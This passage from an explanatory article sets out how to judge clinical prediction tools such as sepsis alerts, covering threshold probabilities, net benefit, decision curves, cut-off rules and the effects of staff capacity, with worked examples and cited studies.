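The threshold probability is the risk at which acting and waiting are equally good on average, so acting is better for patients whose risk is above it. At a threshold probability of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so the benefit of finding one case equals the harm of nine false alarms. At 5% it equals the harm of 19 false alarms, and at 20% the harm of four.

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so nobody has to measure either one. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, suggest asking doctors, for example, how many patients they would biopsy to find one aggressive cancer. A doctor who answers "no more than ten" has a threshold probability of 10%.

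If estimates of the harms exist, an evaluator can calculate the threshold instead. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) do this for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if a woman's cancer goes undetected and 15% if it is found, so the benefit of detection, B, is 80. They put the chance of serious complications from unnecessary surgery at 5%, so the harm, H, is 5. The threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%. The inputs are rough, and guidelines often recommend a threshold of 10% for ADNEX.

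### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the threshold probability to put true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = TP ÷ N − (FP ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of patients. The hypothetical hospital's alert has 180 true positives and 1,164 false positives among 10,000 admissions. At a threshold probability of 10%, its net benefit is 0.0180 − (0.1164 ÷ 9), or 0.0051.

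Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.0051 means the alert is as good as one that finds 51 cases per 10,000 admissions with no false alarms. This alert finds 180, but its false alarms offset the benefit of 129 of them.

Without a tool, the hospital could assess nobody beyond usual care, which has a net benefit of zero, or assess every admission, which would find all 300 cases but produce 9,700 false alarms.

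| Threshold probability | False alarms accepted per case | Alert | Assess everyone | Assess no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0168 | 0.0202 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0119 | −0.0211 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0051 | −0.0778 | 0 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −0.0025 | −0.1412 | 0 |

The alert's net benefit reaches zero at a threshold of 13.4%, which is its PPV. Someone with that threshold will accept about 6.5 false alarms per case, which is the rate the alert produces. Below about 1.4%, assessing everyone is better than following the alert, because about 1.4% of unflagged patients have sepsis (120 of 8,656) and anyone with a lower threshold would want to assess them too. The alert is therefore the best of the three options only for thresholds between about 1.4% and 13.4%.

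A hospital that considers one detected case worth nine false alarms gains nothing from an alert tuned so that exactly one in ten alerts is correct. To be useful, the alert needs a PPV above the threshold probability, which is 10% here.

The first Epic Sepsis Model does worse on the same calculation. By the counts from the 2021 Michigan study, following its alerts has a higher net benefit than assessing everyone or no one only at thresholds between 5.4% and 12.1%. At a threshold of 5%, assessing all 38,455 patients would have had a higher net benefit than following the alerts (0.017 against 0.014). Even these figures overstate the tool's benefit, because they count all 843 flagged sepsis cases as successes, and only 183 of those patients were treated late. If the alert could have helped only those 183, its net benefit would fall to zero at a threshold of 2.6%.

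For some decisions, doctors already act on everyone. Every woman in the ADNEX validation was due for surgery, and the choice was between advanced and conservative surgery. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 benign tumours, which gives a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for advanced surgery for everyone. Dividing the unrounded difference by the odds of the threshold gives about 13 unnecessary advanced operations avoided for every 100 women, after allowing for the 20 cancers that ADNEX missed.

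### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced the decision curve in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with one line for each tool, one for acting on everyone and one for acting on no one. At any threshold, the option with the highest line is the best choice.

In the table above, the alert's cut-off stays the same while the threshold probability changes, but a decision curve normally moves both. For a doctor whose threshold is 15%, the tool flags only patients with a predicted risk of at least 15%, because those are the patients the doctor would act on. If the invented tool's scores follow bell curves of equal width and the hospital has converted them into accurate risks, moving the cut-off makes a large difference.

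| Threshold probability | Net benefit, cut-off fixed | Net benefit, cut-off moved | Admissions flagged after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0119 | 0.0119 | about 1,540 |
| 10% | 0.0051 | 0.0070 | about 650 |
| 15% | −0.0025 | 0.0046 | about 350 |

At a threshold of 15%, the alert does more harm than good with the hospital's cut-off but is beneficial overall with a higher one. Of the flagged patients, 13.4% have sepsis, but a patient who only just reaches the hospital's cut-off has a risk of about 5.6%. Someone with a threshold of 10% would not want an alert for that patient.

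A hospital about to switch on one alert for everybody needs the fixed calculation, which shows how the alert performs as the hospital has set it up. The decision curve shows what the score could achieve if each user's cut-off matched their own threshold, and can then show whether a different cut-off would be better for the hospital's alert.

Moving the cut-off like this works only if the predicted risks are calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, cite a prostate cancer model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. Even well-calibrated risks can mislead if they already include the effect of the treatment patients usually get.

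A sepsis score from 0 to 100 is not necessarily a percentage risk. In the Tufts study by Tuttle and colleagues, only 14.5% of the stays flagged at a score of 25 or more involved sepsis. If the score were a percentage risk, at least 25% should have. A decision curve that treated Epic's scores as percentage risks would therefore apply the wrong cut-off at every threshold.

An evaluator can deal with this by treating the alert as a yes-or-no test with a fixed cut-off, as in the first table. This needs no calibration, but the results apply only to that cut-off.

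Alternatively, the evaluator can convert the scores into risks, usually with a logistic regression of the outcome on the score. *Early assessment of maternal bleeding* converted a points score for predicting death or near-death in bleeding women this way before calculating net benefit. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* did the same with its model's output. It fitted the conversion on the training data, which is sensible because fitting and testing it on the same patients would make the tool look better than it is.

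Van Calster and colleagues describe another measure, expected cost, which does not tie the cut-off to the weights. The evaluator decides how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, then tries every cut-off and keeps the one with the lowest expected cost. For ADNEX, with a missed cancer counted as nine times worse than a false alarm, the best cut-off was a predicted risk of 6%. For a calibrated model, it would have been near 10%. The lower cut-off fits the finding that ADNEX underestimated the risk in these women. Expected cost depends only on how the tool ranks patients, so it suits an uncalibrated score, but the best cut-off in one set of records may not be the best in another.

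### Choosing a range of thresholds

Doctors disagree about thresholds, so an evaluator should choose a range of them before looking at any results. In the 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues, a urologist would do about ten prostate biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, and has colleagues who would act at a risk of 6% or 7%. To this urologist, a biopsy makes no sense below a 5% risk, because about 5% of all 70-year-olds have such a cancer and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might want a risk of 15% before agreeing, but hardly anyone would refuse at more than 20%, so the range is 5% to 20%.

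The urologist's argument applies to one action, and a different action needs a different range of thresholds. In the invented hospital, wrongly putting a patient on the daily watchlist does less harm than a false bedside alert, so the watchlist's thresholds should be lower. If the alert led straight to antibiotics without an examination, its thresholds should probably be higher.

Suppose the hospital asks its nurses and doctors how many patients they would assess to find one case of sepsis, and their answers range from 7 to 20. Their thresholds then range from about 14% down to 5%. At its present cut-off, the alert is better than doing nothing for nearly all of them, but not for those with thresholds near 14%. Vickers and colleagues would call such a tool unproven, or useful only to people with particular preferences. The hospital could raise the cut-off and repeat the calculation.

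The range of 1.4% to 13.4% does not show that staff's thresholds should fall within it. The 2019 guide calls it a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding to think that it does. A threshold depends on the harms and benefits of acting, and a tool's results don't measure how bad it is to miss a case.

### Weights that nobody chose

Researchers often skip this step and use the cut-off that maximises a statistic, commonly the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that maximising the index weights missed cases against false alarms in a way that depends on prevalence, although its equal weighting of sensitivity and specificity seems neutral. One missed case counts as much as *n* false alarms, where *n* is the number of people without the condition for each person with it.

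In the invented hospital, that is 9,700 ÷ 300, or about 32 false alarms for each missed case. In a unit where 20% of patients had sepsis, it would be four. Smits points out that lung cancer is more common in men than in women, but an oncologist is unlikely to think a missed case therefore matters less in men. Smits objects to using the index by default but does not reject it outright, since a screening test for a rare disease probably should have a low threshold if a positive result only means a visit to the doctor.

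The F1 score, common in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, and ignores true negatives. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that, for calibrated risks, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. The invented tool can reach an F1 of about 0.28, so its cut-off is a risk of about 14%, at which a missed case counts as much as six false alarms. With a better tool whose maximum F1 is 0.6, the cut-off would be 30% and a missed case would count as little more than two. Maximising F1 therefore gives missed cases less weight as the tool improves, even though missing sepsis is just as serious.

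Here is what each rule would do with the invented tool, again assuming bell curves and accurate risks.

| Rule for the cut-off | False alarms that one missed case is worth | Admissions flagged | Sepsis cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the Youden index | 32 | about 2,530 | 229 |
| Threshold probability of 10% | 9 | about 650 | 128 |
| Maximise F1 | 6 | about 380 | 97 |

The Youden rule gives staff more than six times as many patients to assess as the F1 rule does, but under either rule, nobody at the hospital has said how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more case of sepsis.

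In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from three machine learning conferences and found that most relied on a single fixed threshold or on performance among the top-scoring cases. They recommend scoring forecasts over a limited range of plausible thresholds instead, and provide software for doing so.

### What Van Calster and colleagues recommend

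Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two requirements. A measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with the wrong probabilities cannot be expected to score better than one with the right probabilities. It should also either assess only statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both requirements, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

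Their ADNEX data show why properness matters. ADNEX had underestimated the risk of cancer, so they recalibrated it, which left its ranking of patients unchanged and brought its probabilities closer to the truth. Every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got markedly worse, so a researcher relying on accuracy or F1 would have rejected the better model.

They recommend that every validation report four things:

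- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the event.

The last of these shows how far the two groups overlap. For ADNEX, most benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while the cancers had moderate to high ones. A hospital planning an alert could use such a plot to see how many patients have predicted risks close to the cut-off, where a small change to it would flag many more of them. Evaluations can also report sensitivity and specificity, or PPV and negative predictive value, as extra description. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same four recommendations.

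Calibration and AUROC are still worth checking because they help explain a poor net benefit. If the model ranks patients poorly, it needs better predictors. If only its calibration is poor, a simple adjustment may be enough.

### The Applicability Area

A decision curve holds the prevalence fixed and varies the threshold. *Applicability Area* (Liu, Wei and Lehmann, 2023 preprint) holds the ratio of benefit to harm fixed and varies the prevalence. This follows Pauker and Kassirer, who showed that a test is worth doing only when the patient's risk lies between two limits. Below the lower limit the doctor should not treat, and above the upper limit the doctor should treat without testing.

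If missing one case of sepsis is as bad as nine false alarms, the invented alert (60% sensitivity, 88% specificity) is better than both assessing everyone and assessing no one wherever the prevalence of sepsis is between 2.2% and 19.6%. The Applicability Area adds up the widths of these ranges across all possible cut-offs. It runs from 0, for a model that is never worth using, to a maximum of 1.

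Liu and colleagues trained 40 models on each of three public medical datasets, combining five kinds of model with eight settings for the relative weight of each type of error. On the diabetes data, the model with the largest area ranked 23rd by AUROC.

In that comparison, the model with the highest AUROC (0.835) had the second-largest area, almost the same as the largest, so someone who picked by AUROC would have lost very little. The cervical cancer data are stronger evidence, because the model with the highest AUROC (0.964) had an area of 0.010, while the model with the second-highest AUROC had an area of 0.350.

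The area seems to increase with the number of workable cut-offs a model has, which matters little once someone has chosen a good one. On the kidney disease data, models with a perfect AUROC had areas from 0.553 to 0.810, although a model that ranks everyone correctly has at least one cut-off that makes no mistakes. The area also includes prevalences that no hospital will see, and it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no estimate of uncertainty yet. The range of prevalences at the cut-off a hospital means to use is probably more helpful than the total area.

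### Objections to net benefit

A single threshold ignores differences between patients. Statins may be worthwhile for someone with liver disease only at a higher cardiovascular risk than for other people, and some patients dislike medical procedures. Vickers and colleagues reply that the range of thresholds already covers such differences. If a tool is the best option across the whole range, it is the best option whatever a patient prefers.

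This holds for a score like QRISK3, where the doctor and patient see the estimated risk and can apply their own threshold. Wynants and colleagues favour showing the number in such consultations and reserve fixed risk groups for situations that need immediate action. The reply is weaker for a bedside alert, which has one cut-off for everybody. The reply also assumes that a tool works equally well for patients with different thresholds. Patients with weakened immune systems might deserve a lower threshold for sepsis, but their sepsis may also be harder to detect with software because they often have no fever. The invented hospital should calculate net benefit for these patients separately.

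Another objection is that a score can inform many decisions. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, note that doctors use QRISK scores to decide on lifestyle advice, help with stopping smoking, statins, blood pressure drugs and how often to see the patient. Adding up the net benefits of these decisions doesn't work, because a true positive is worth more when the treatment is more effective. Averaging net benefit over patients with different thresholds has the same flaw. They imagine one group with a threshold of 10% for whom treatment hardly matters, and another with a threshold of 11% for whom it is a matter of life and death. A plain average treats the two groups alike, although the second should count for much more.

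For each threshold, continuous net benefit multiplies the model's true positives by the benefit of the matching treatment and its false positives by that treatment's harm, then subtracts the second product from the first. It adds up these differences across thresholds and rescales the total to keep it in units of true positives.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this approach on data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. They compared two prediction models, a version of the larger model that showed only "high" or "low" risk, and a simple rule based on four risk markers. For lifestyle advice and monitoring, the full model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people, and the smaller model and the marker rule each scored 7.3. On ordinary net benefit for prescribing statins at a 10% threshold, the full model and its high-or-low version tied for first.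 The researchers say the two measures gave similar results partly because the same models led across the whole range of thresholds, and that results might differ for models whose ranking changes with the threshold.

The weights came from a discussion with one clinician. The paper presents the method as an addition to decision curves and advises against it where nobody can estimate the weights even roughly. The method suits a score with many uses, such as QRISK3, but the invented hospital's alert prompts one action, so it doesn't need the method.

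How to treat uncertainty is more contentious. If the invented hospital had tested its alert on only 2,000 admissions and found the same proportions, the net benefit at 10% would still be 0.0051, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.001 to 0.011. Because this interval includes zero, many researchers would say the alert had not been shown to work.

In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues reject significance tests here. Their example is a person hurrying home who can take either of two buses, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. Although the difference is not statistically significant, the person should take the faster bus, because they have to take one and have no reason to prefer the slower. In the same way, a hospital that waits for a p-value below 0.05 is choosing to have no alert, which on the evidence so far is the worse option. Vickers and colleagues accept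 that a confidence interval can help show whether more research is worthwhile.

The argument is sound within limits, but switching on an alert is harder to reverse than catching a bus, and a hospital can also keep collecting data before it decides. The trouble and expense of adopting a tool are good reasons for caution. A significance test leaves them out, so they should be counted against the tool in the calculation, where people can see and dispute them.

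The basic net benefit calculation leaves out the burden of the tests a model requires. Vickers and colleagues account for it by subtracting a "test harm", which is 1 divided by the number of patients staff would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. For example, if staff would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one prostate cancer, a model that needs an MRI scan has a test harm of 1/30, or about 0.033.

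The invented hospital's score uses data that staff have already recorded, so its test harm is close to zero. If it needed an extra blood test from every patient, and staff would do at most 100 of these tests to find one case, the test harm would be 0.01. Net benefit would then fall from 0.0119 to 0.0019 at a 5% threshold and would be negative at 10%. Wynants and colleagues would leave financial costs to a full economic analysis after validation. Staff time is harder to postpone, because the net benefit calculation assumes that a nurse is free to answer all 1,344 flags.

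## Allowing for staff capacity and for how much the response helps

Net benefit treats every true positive as a gain, which is right only if someone acts on each flag and the action helps. The invented hospital's alert flags 1,344 admissions, but suppose staff have time to review only 500. They choose the 500 with the highest scores, and 20% of these patients, or 100, have sepsis. (The bell curves used earlier would give about 112, so this is slightly pessimistic.) Staff have already recognised the sepsis in 60 of them, which leaves 40 patients whom the alert could help. If earlier treatment cuts each one's risk of death by 2 percentage points, the alert averts about 0.8 deaths:

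500 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.8

With unlimited time, staff would review all 1,344 flags and find 180 cases, 72 of them not yet recognised. That would avert about 1.4 deaths.

The calculation multiplies the number of patients whose care the alert changes (reach) by how much the change helps each of them (effect). This alert has 180 true positives, but it reaches only 40 patients. The table changes one assumption at a time.

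| Change | Deaths averted |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Staff review all 1,344 flags | 1.4 |
| Staff review the first 500 flags to arrive, whatever the score | 0.5 |
| The tool has an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 0.84 | 1.1 |
| 20% of the true cases are unrecognised, or 75% | 0.4, or 1.5 |
| Earlier treatment cuts the risk of death by 0.5 points, or 4 points | 0.2, or 1.6 |

Doubling either the share of cases that are unrecognised or the effect of treatment doubles the number of deaths averted. Adding staff time helps less, because only 9.5% of the 844 flags that would otherwise go unreviewed are true positives. Reviewing every flag takes 2.7 times as much work but averts 1.8 times as many deaths.

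The effect of earlier treatment probably matters most. It could be close to zero, and a validation on old records gives no estimate of it. The share of unrecognised cases also varies widely, but a hospital can estimate it from its own records. In the 2021 Michigan study, 22% of the sepsis patients flagged by the first Epic model got late treatment. Of the patients the second version caught at Oregon, it flagged about three-quarters before staff had recognised the problem.

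Choosing the 500 highest scores is also difficult because flags arrive one at a time. The hospital could raise the cut-off until it expects 500 flags a year, or about 1.4 a day. But if flags arrive at random and staff can review two a day, about one in six will not be reviewed on the day it arrives, even though staff have capacity for 730 a year.

### Net benefit when resources are limited

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, define realised net benefit as the net benefit a hospital can achieve with the resources it has.

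In the invented hospital, at a threshold probability of 10%, reviewing all the flags gives a net benefit of 0.0051. Reviewing only the 500 highest-scoring flags gives slightly more, 0.0056, because the proportion of true positives among the other 844 is just below the one in ten that staff would accept. Reviewing the first 500 to arrive gives only 0.0019. At this threshold, a small team therefore loses no benefit if it reviews the highest scores, but loses nearly two-thirds if it works first come, first served. At a threshold of 5%, the limit of 500 reduces the net benefit from 0.0119 to 0.0079 even when the team picks the highest scores.

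Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are free. The bed limit reduced the net benefit. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of the loss, but with a heavier penalty for false positives. The best way to allocate the beds also changed. A planner could do this calculation before introducing a tool, and might decide to look for more beds instead of a better model.

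The method still gives each true positive the same value. If the 60 patients in whom staff had already recognised sepsis count as false alarms, the net benefit of reviewing the 500 highest scores drops to −0.0011. Bed and staffing limits can also change from hour to hour, so a calculation based on the usual limits may be too optimistic for a busy night.

### When true positives match the harm prevented

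Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, work out when the usual counts of true and false positives are informative about the outcomes a tool would prevent. In the simplest case, the tool scores each patient once, staff act on every flag, and the past records come from care without that action. The number of true positives is then the most outcomes the tool could have prevented, because staff would get no flag for the other patients who had the outcome.

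Using true positives to compare two tools takes one more condition, which is that the action cuts everyone's risk in the same proportion. If ρ is the risk with the action divided by the risk without it, then

outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives

Suppose the action prevents the outcome in half of the true positives. Using a tool with 100 true positives then prevents 50 outcomes, and using one with 80 prevents 40. The evaluator doesn't need to know the proportion to rank the tools, because the one with more true positives prevents more outcomes at any proportion above zero.

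A sepsis alert does not meet these conditions. When the old records were made, staff were already treating sepsis, often before the alert would have fired. The alert also predicts sepsis, whereas the hospital wants to prevent deaths. So the upper limit for the invented hospital is however many of the 180 patients would otherwise have died, which is far fewer than 180.

Repeated predictions cause a further problem, because the response to one alert can change later scores. Patient A, in the earlier example, set off alerts at 11 a.m., noon, 5 p.m. and 6 p.m., and developed sepsis at 8 p.m. If the 11 a.m. alert had been live, a nurse might have examined the patient and a doctor might have started antibiotics. That would have changed the afternoon's temperature and blood pressure, and therefore the scores. But the old record shows only what happened without a response, so the evaluator counts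 two correct alerts at 5 and 6 p.m. that might never have fired.

Schuler and colleagues reject estimating benefit by counting every score separately. This method gives the number of alerts that would fire if alerts had no effect on the patient, in which case they wouldn't be worth sending. A fixed prediction horizon adds another error, because an alert may prevent outcomes that would have happened after the horizon ended. Testing the scores at one chosen hour avoids these problems, but only for a tool that will run only at that hour.

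They recommend counting only each patient's first alert, and counting it as a true positive if the outcome occurs at any later time. Until the first alert, a patient's historical record matches what would have happened with the tool switched on, so the number of first alerts is a fair estimate of the workload if staff ignore later alerts. The number of true positives is an upper limit on the outcomes prevented. The invented hospital's 1,344 flags and 180 true positives were counted this way.

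To test this, they simulated patients as points on a line, pushed to the right by a steady force and by random forces. A point that moved more than one unit to the right had the bad outcome. The treatment was a push to the left, which came too late if the point was already moving fast. They built a model to predict the outcome, counted first alerts in records of untreated patients, and then ran a simulated trial with 1,000 patients for each threshold.

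| Alert threshold | First alerts | True positives | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 908 | 702 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 435 | 348 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 136 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 13 | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 looks reasonable on the old records but cuts the number of outcomes prevented by almost 90%. On those records, the PPV rises from 77% to 80%, and the tool catches half as many cases with half as many alerts. Fewer outcomes are prevented presumably because points with higher scores were already moving too fast to stop. (In the last row, the 27 exceeds the supposed limit of 13, probably by chance.) Real patients are not points on a line, so the sizes of these effects mean little, but a higher cut-off on a sepsis score could easily delay alerts in the same way.

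Schuler and colleagues also counted alerts from the Advanced Alert Monitor, which scores hospital patients every hour for their risk of getting much worse within 12 hours. At a threshold of 2%, counting every hourly score gave about 1.27 million alerts, of which 4.3% were correct. Counting only first alerts gave 131,296, of which 8.9% were correct.

First-alert counting also has a weakness, because it treats a flag as a success even if sepsis begins days later. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit may not be useful for comparing tools when the response must come at the right time, as it must for sepsis. When past records include both patients who received the action and patients who did not, they prefer to estimate its effect directly.

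### High risk and capacity to benefit

In the simulation, it was often too late to save the points with the highest scores, and the same can be true of patients. Schuler and colleagues describe two tools with the same sensitivity, one of which finds patients who are "too far gone" while the other finds patients who would respond to treatment. The second tool is far more useful, but the usual figures do not distinguish between them.

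In a hypothetical programme, nurses phone patients after discharge to prevent readmissions. One group has advanced heart failure and several other illnesses. Without a call, 50% of them are readmitted within a month, and a call lowers this only to 48% because the disease itself causes the readmissions. Another group is recovering well but has gone home with a confusing set of new medicines. A call to sort out the medicines lowers their risk from 25% to 17%.

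If nurses call the patients a tool ranks as highest risk, they will call the first group. Every 100 calls will reach 50 patients who would otherwise have been readmitted, but will prevent only two readmissions. Calling 100 people in the second group would prevent eight, even though only 25 of those people would have been readmitted without the call. The first choice would still score twice as high in a validation, because the score is based on correct predictions.

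The same thing could happen with the sepsis alert. Suppose staff have already recognised 75% of the true cases among the 500 highest scores, because those patients look the sickest. If 72 of the 180 true cases are still unrecognised, 25 of them are in the top 500 and 47 are among the other 844 flags. Reviewing the top 500 would then avert 0.5 deaths and reviewing the rest would avert 0.9, so reviewing the lower scores would avert slightly more deaths per review.

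Ranking patients by expected benefit requires estimating how much the action changes each person's risk. *Targeting resources efficiently and justifiably by combining causal machine learning and theory* proposes doing this for limited resources in general, using large datasets and rules about the direction of an effect, which let experts keep some control over the allocation. But effects are much harder to estimate than risks, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the action. A hospital with a few hundred sepsis cases a year is unlikely to be able to estimate them on its own.

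*Just Trial Once* (2025) compares simulated alert tools on accuracy and patient survival, and uses a simulated trial of two of them to set limits on how a third would perform. One tool in the trial sent alerts for one type of patient, and the second sent them for the other two types. The untested tool sent alerts for all three types, and even the lowest estimate of survival with it was higher than survival with either tested tool.

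### Simulating a readmission programme

A planner can also simulate the whole process, including staff rotas and delays, before anyone uses the tool. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) does this for 19,331 surgical admissions at a hospital in Los Angeles, 969 of which led to an emergency readmission within 30 days. In the simulation, a clinician sees the eight available patients with the highest predicted risk on each working day. The table shows how many of these patients were later readmitted.

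| Prediction model | When scores are available | AUROC | Mondays only | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model with laboratory results | From the day after surgery | 0.85 | 258 | 672 |
| New model without laboratory results | From the end of surgery | 0.73 | 155 | 502 |
| LACE score | On the day of discharge | 0.74 | 91 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL score | On the day of discharge | 0.72 | 86 | 437 |

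The last three have almost the same AUROC and similar net benefits at a 10% cut-off. But with a Monday clinic, the new model without laboratory results finds about 70% more readmissions than LACE, despite a slightly lower AUROC. The clinician can use LACE only for patients going home that Monday, so has to fill some of the eight places with people at low risk. With the new model, anyone who has had surgery and is still in hospital is eligible. The advantage shrinks when the clinician works every weekday.

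Mišić and colleagues assumed that seeing patients prevents 10% of their readmissions. A Monday clinic costing $72,600 over the simulated period would then save about $375,000 in readmission costs with the best model and $125,000 with HOSPITAL. To break even, the clinic would need to prevent 1.9% of readmissions with the best model and 5.8% with HOSPITAL.

The 10% is also the same for every patient, so the patients most likely to be readmitted are automatically the best ones to see. The simulation therefore could not have revealed a problem like the one with the phone calls.

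### Advance care planning at Stanford

Advance care planning means talking to seriously ill patients about the care they would want and writing down the answers. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated a programme at Stanford Hospital in which the medical team offers this conversation to patients with a high predicted risk of dying within 12 months.

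The study used predictions for 178 real admissions, the patients' lengths of stay, the number of admissions per day (9.4 on average) and a nurse's judgement of which patients were suitable. It assigned each kind of result a cost, taken largely from a trial of palliative care consultations. The model had an AUROC of 0.86. The study compared the benefit over 5,000 simulated days with a best case in which every suitable patient the model flags has the conversation.

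| Obstacle | Share of the best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| Staff can have one conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| 30% of patients cannot take part for non-clinical reasons | Just under 75% |
| Conversations take two days on average to complete, and some patients go home first | About 75% |
| Conversations take four days on average | 62.5% |
| 10% cannot take part, staff can have three conversations a day, and each takes two days | About 65% |
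| The same, but an outpatient service reaches half of those missed | 76% |

A capacity of five conversations a day was almost as good as unlimited capacity, because few days had four or more suitable patients. An outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients did more good than one extra conversation a day in hospital, whatever the starting capacity. A hospital could therefore get more benefit from the same model by following up patients after discharge than by hiring more ward staff.

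The simulation probably understates how much a shortage of staff reduces the benefit. The daily limit applied only to true positives, so a team with time for one conversation never used it on an unsuitable patient, as real teams would. Jung and colleagues also measure benefit as money saved on health care in the six months after discharge, but a patient who dies sooner also costs less. They acknowledge that the real aim is care that follows patients' wishes, which spending does not measure.

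### APLUS and Stanford's FURM assessments

Stanford Health Care now assesses every AI system proposed for use there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable models. The process begins with defining the use, simulating the workflow, projecting the finances and reviewing the ethics. Later stages cover plans for installation, a silent test and monitoring.

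The simulations use APLUS, an open-source program. The user specifies the steps of the workflow, the chance that a patient moves from one step to the next, the limits on staff, and the value of each final result. The user also supplies a file of patients with their risk scores and true diagnoses.

One of the assessments covered peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, which doctors often miss. As APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* explains, the simulation sends about 35 patients a day to a clinic, and a specialist can see two of those referred. The scores come from three models with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.91 and 0.96. The team compared two ways of using them:

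- Nurses review the day's scores and refer patients to the specialist. Being able to review more than about three patients a day added nothing, because the specialist was already full. When the nurses started from the highest scores, the three models gave much the same benefit.
- Each patient's doctor gets an alert during the visit. The best model beat alerting doctors about everyone only if doctors read more than 40% of the alerts.

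Some of the assumptions favour one workflow over the other. Doctors in the simulation ignore alerts at random, whereas real doctors may well ignore the ones they have good reason to doubt. The simulated nurses never ignore a score. The specialist always chooses the best treatment, which probably makes every referral look more valuable than it would be in practice. The simulation also treats the recorded diagnoses as the true ones, although the programme is meant to find undiagnosed disease. It would therefore count a patient with undiagnosed disease as healthy, and a correct flag for that patient as a false alarm.

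Callahan and colleagues report six assessments, two of which led to implementation: the artery disease tool and one that improves documentation and billing codes. Stanford did not go ahead with a tool to screen for a type of heart attack because it would have affected only about 150 patients a year. A tool for sepsis that develops in hospital would have affected about 2,700, but the projected cost of missed cases was so high compared with the benefit of the cases found that the tool would have needed outside funding.

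This kind of analysis can mislead, as the financial projection for artery disease shows. A significant part of the expected margin came from testing patients without the disease, and profit rose as the model flagged more people. Insurers might object, as the assessment notes. A hospital that looked only at the projection would have a reason to lower the threshold and test more people without the disease. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* reports that the model is now running there, so the hospital can compare the simulation with actual results.

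### Comparing alerts with usual care

A simulation can also give a tool credit for work that staff would have done anyway. Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, avoided this in a study of two hospital sites in Sherbrooke, Quebec. They wanted alerts to prompt doctors to discuss goals of care with patients in their last year of life. They used a code status order, which records whether the patient wants resuscitation, as the sign that a discussion had taken place.

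Of 3,773 hospital stays near the end of life, 2,599 (69%) already had an order, so alerts could have added one to at most the other 1,174. Taseen and Ethier set the threshold for each of their four models to flag 10% of admissions, or about six a day, so that the workload would be the same. If every alert had led to an order, the share of these stays with an order would have risen by 5.4 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model, and staff would have needed 5.4 to 10.9 alerts for each extra order.

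The best model was thus about twice as useful as the worst, although the AUROCs of all four ranged from just 0.79 to 0.86. Only two had a higher net benefit than usual care at the alert rates the researchers had in mind.

They also imagine a rule that sends an alert for exactly the patients who already have a do-not-resuscitate order. It would have a PPV of 43.5% for death within a year but would be useless, because doctors have already had the conversation with them.

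The main weakness is the assumption that every alert leads to an order, which can be far from true. *Provider Interaction With an Electronic Health Record Notification to Identify Eligible Patients* describes a trial of advance care planning in primary care, in which 45 clinicians received 17,047 notifications about 2,877 patients and referred 290 of these patients (10.1%) to the study. A quarter of the 2,877 later died, so the score had found many people who were seriously ill. Referring someone to a study differs from talking about resuscitation, and doctors in Quebec might respond more often. But if they acted on only 10% of alerts, the best model's roughly 400 extra orders a year would fall to about 40.

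## When treatment changes the outcome being predicted

A doctor who acts on an alert may prevent the event that the tool predicted. Doctors also treated the patients in the records used to build the tool, usually without any tool, so those records show how patients fared with the care they got. The tool can therefore give a low risk to patients like those who did well only because doctors treated them.

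### Pneumonia and asthma

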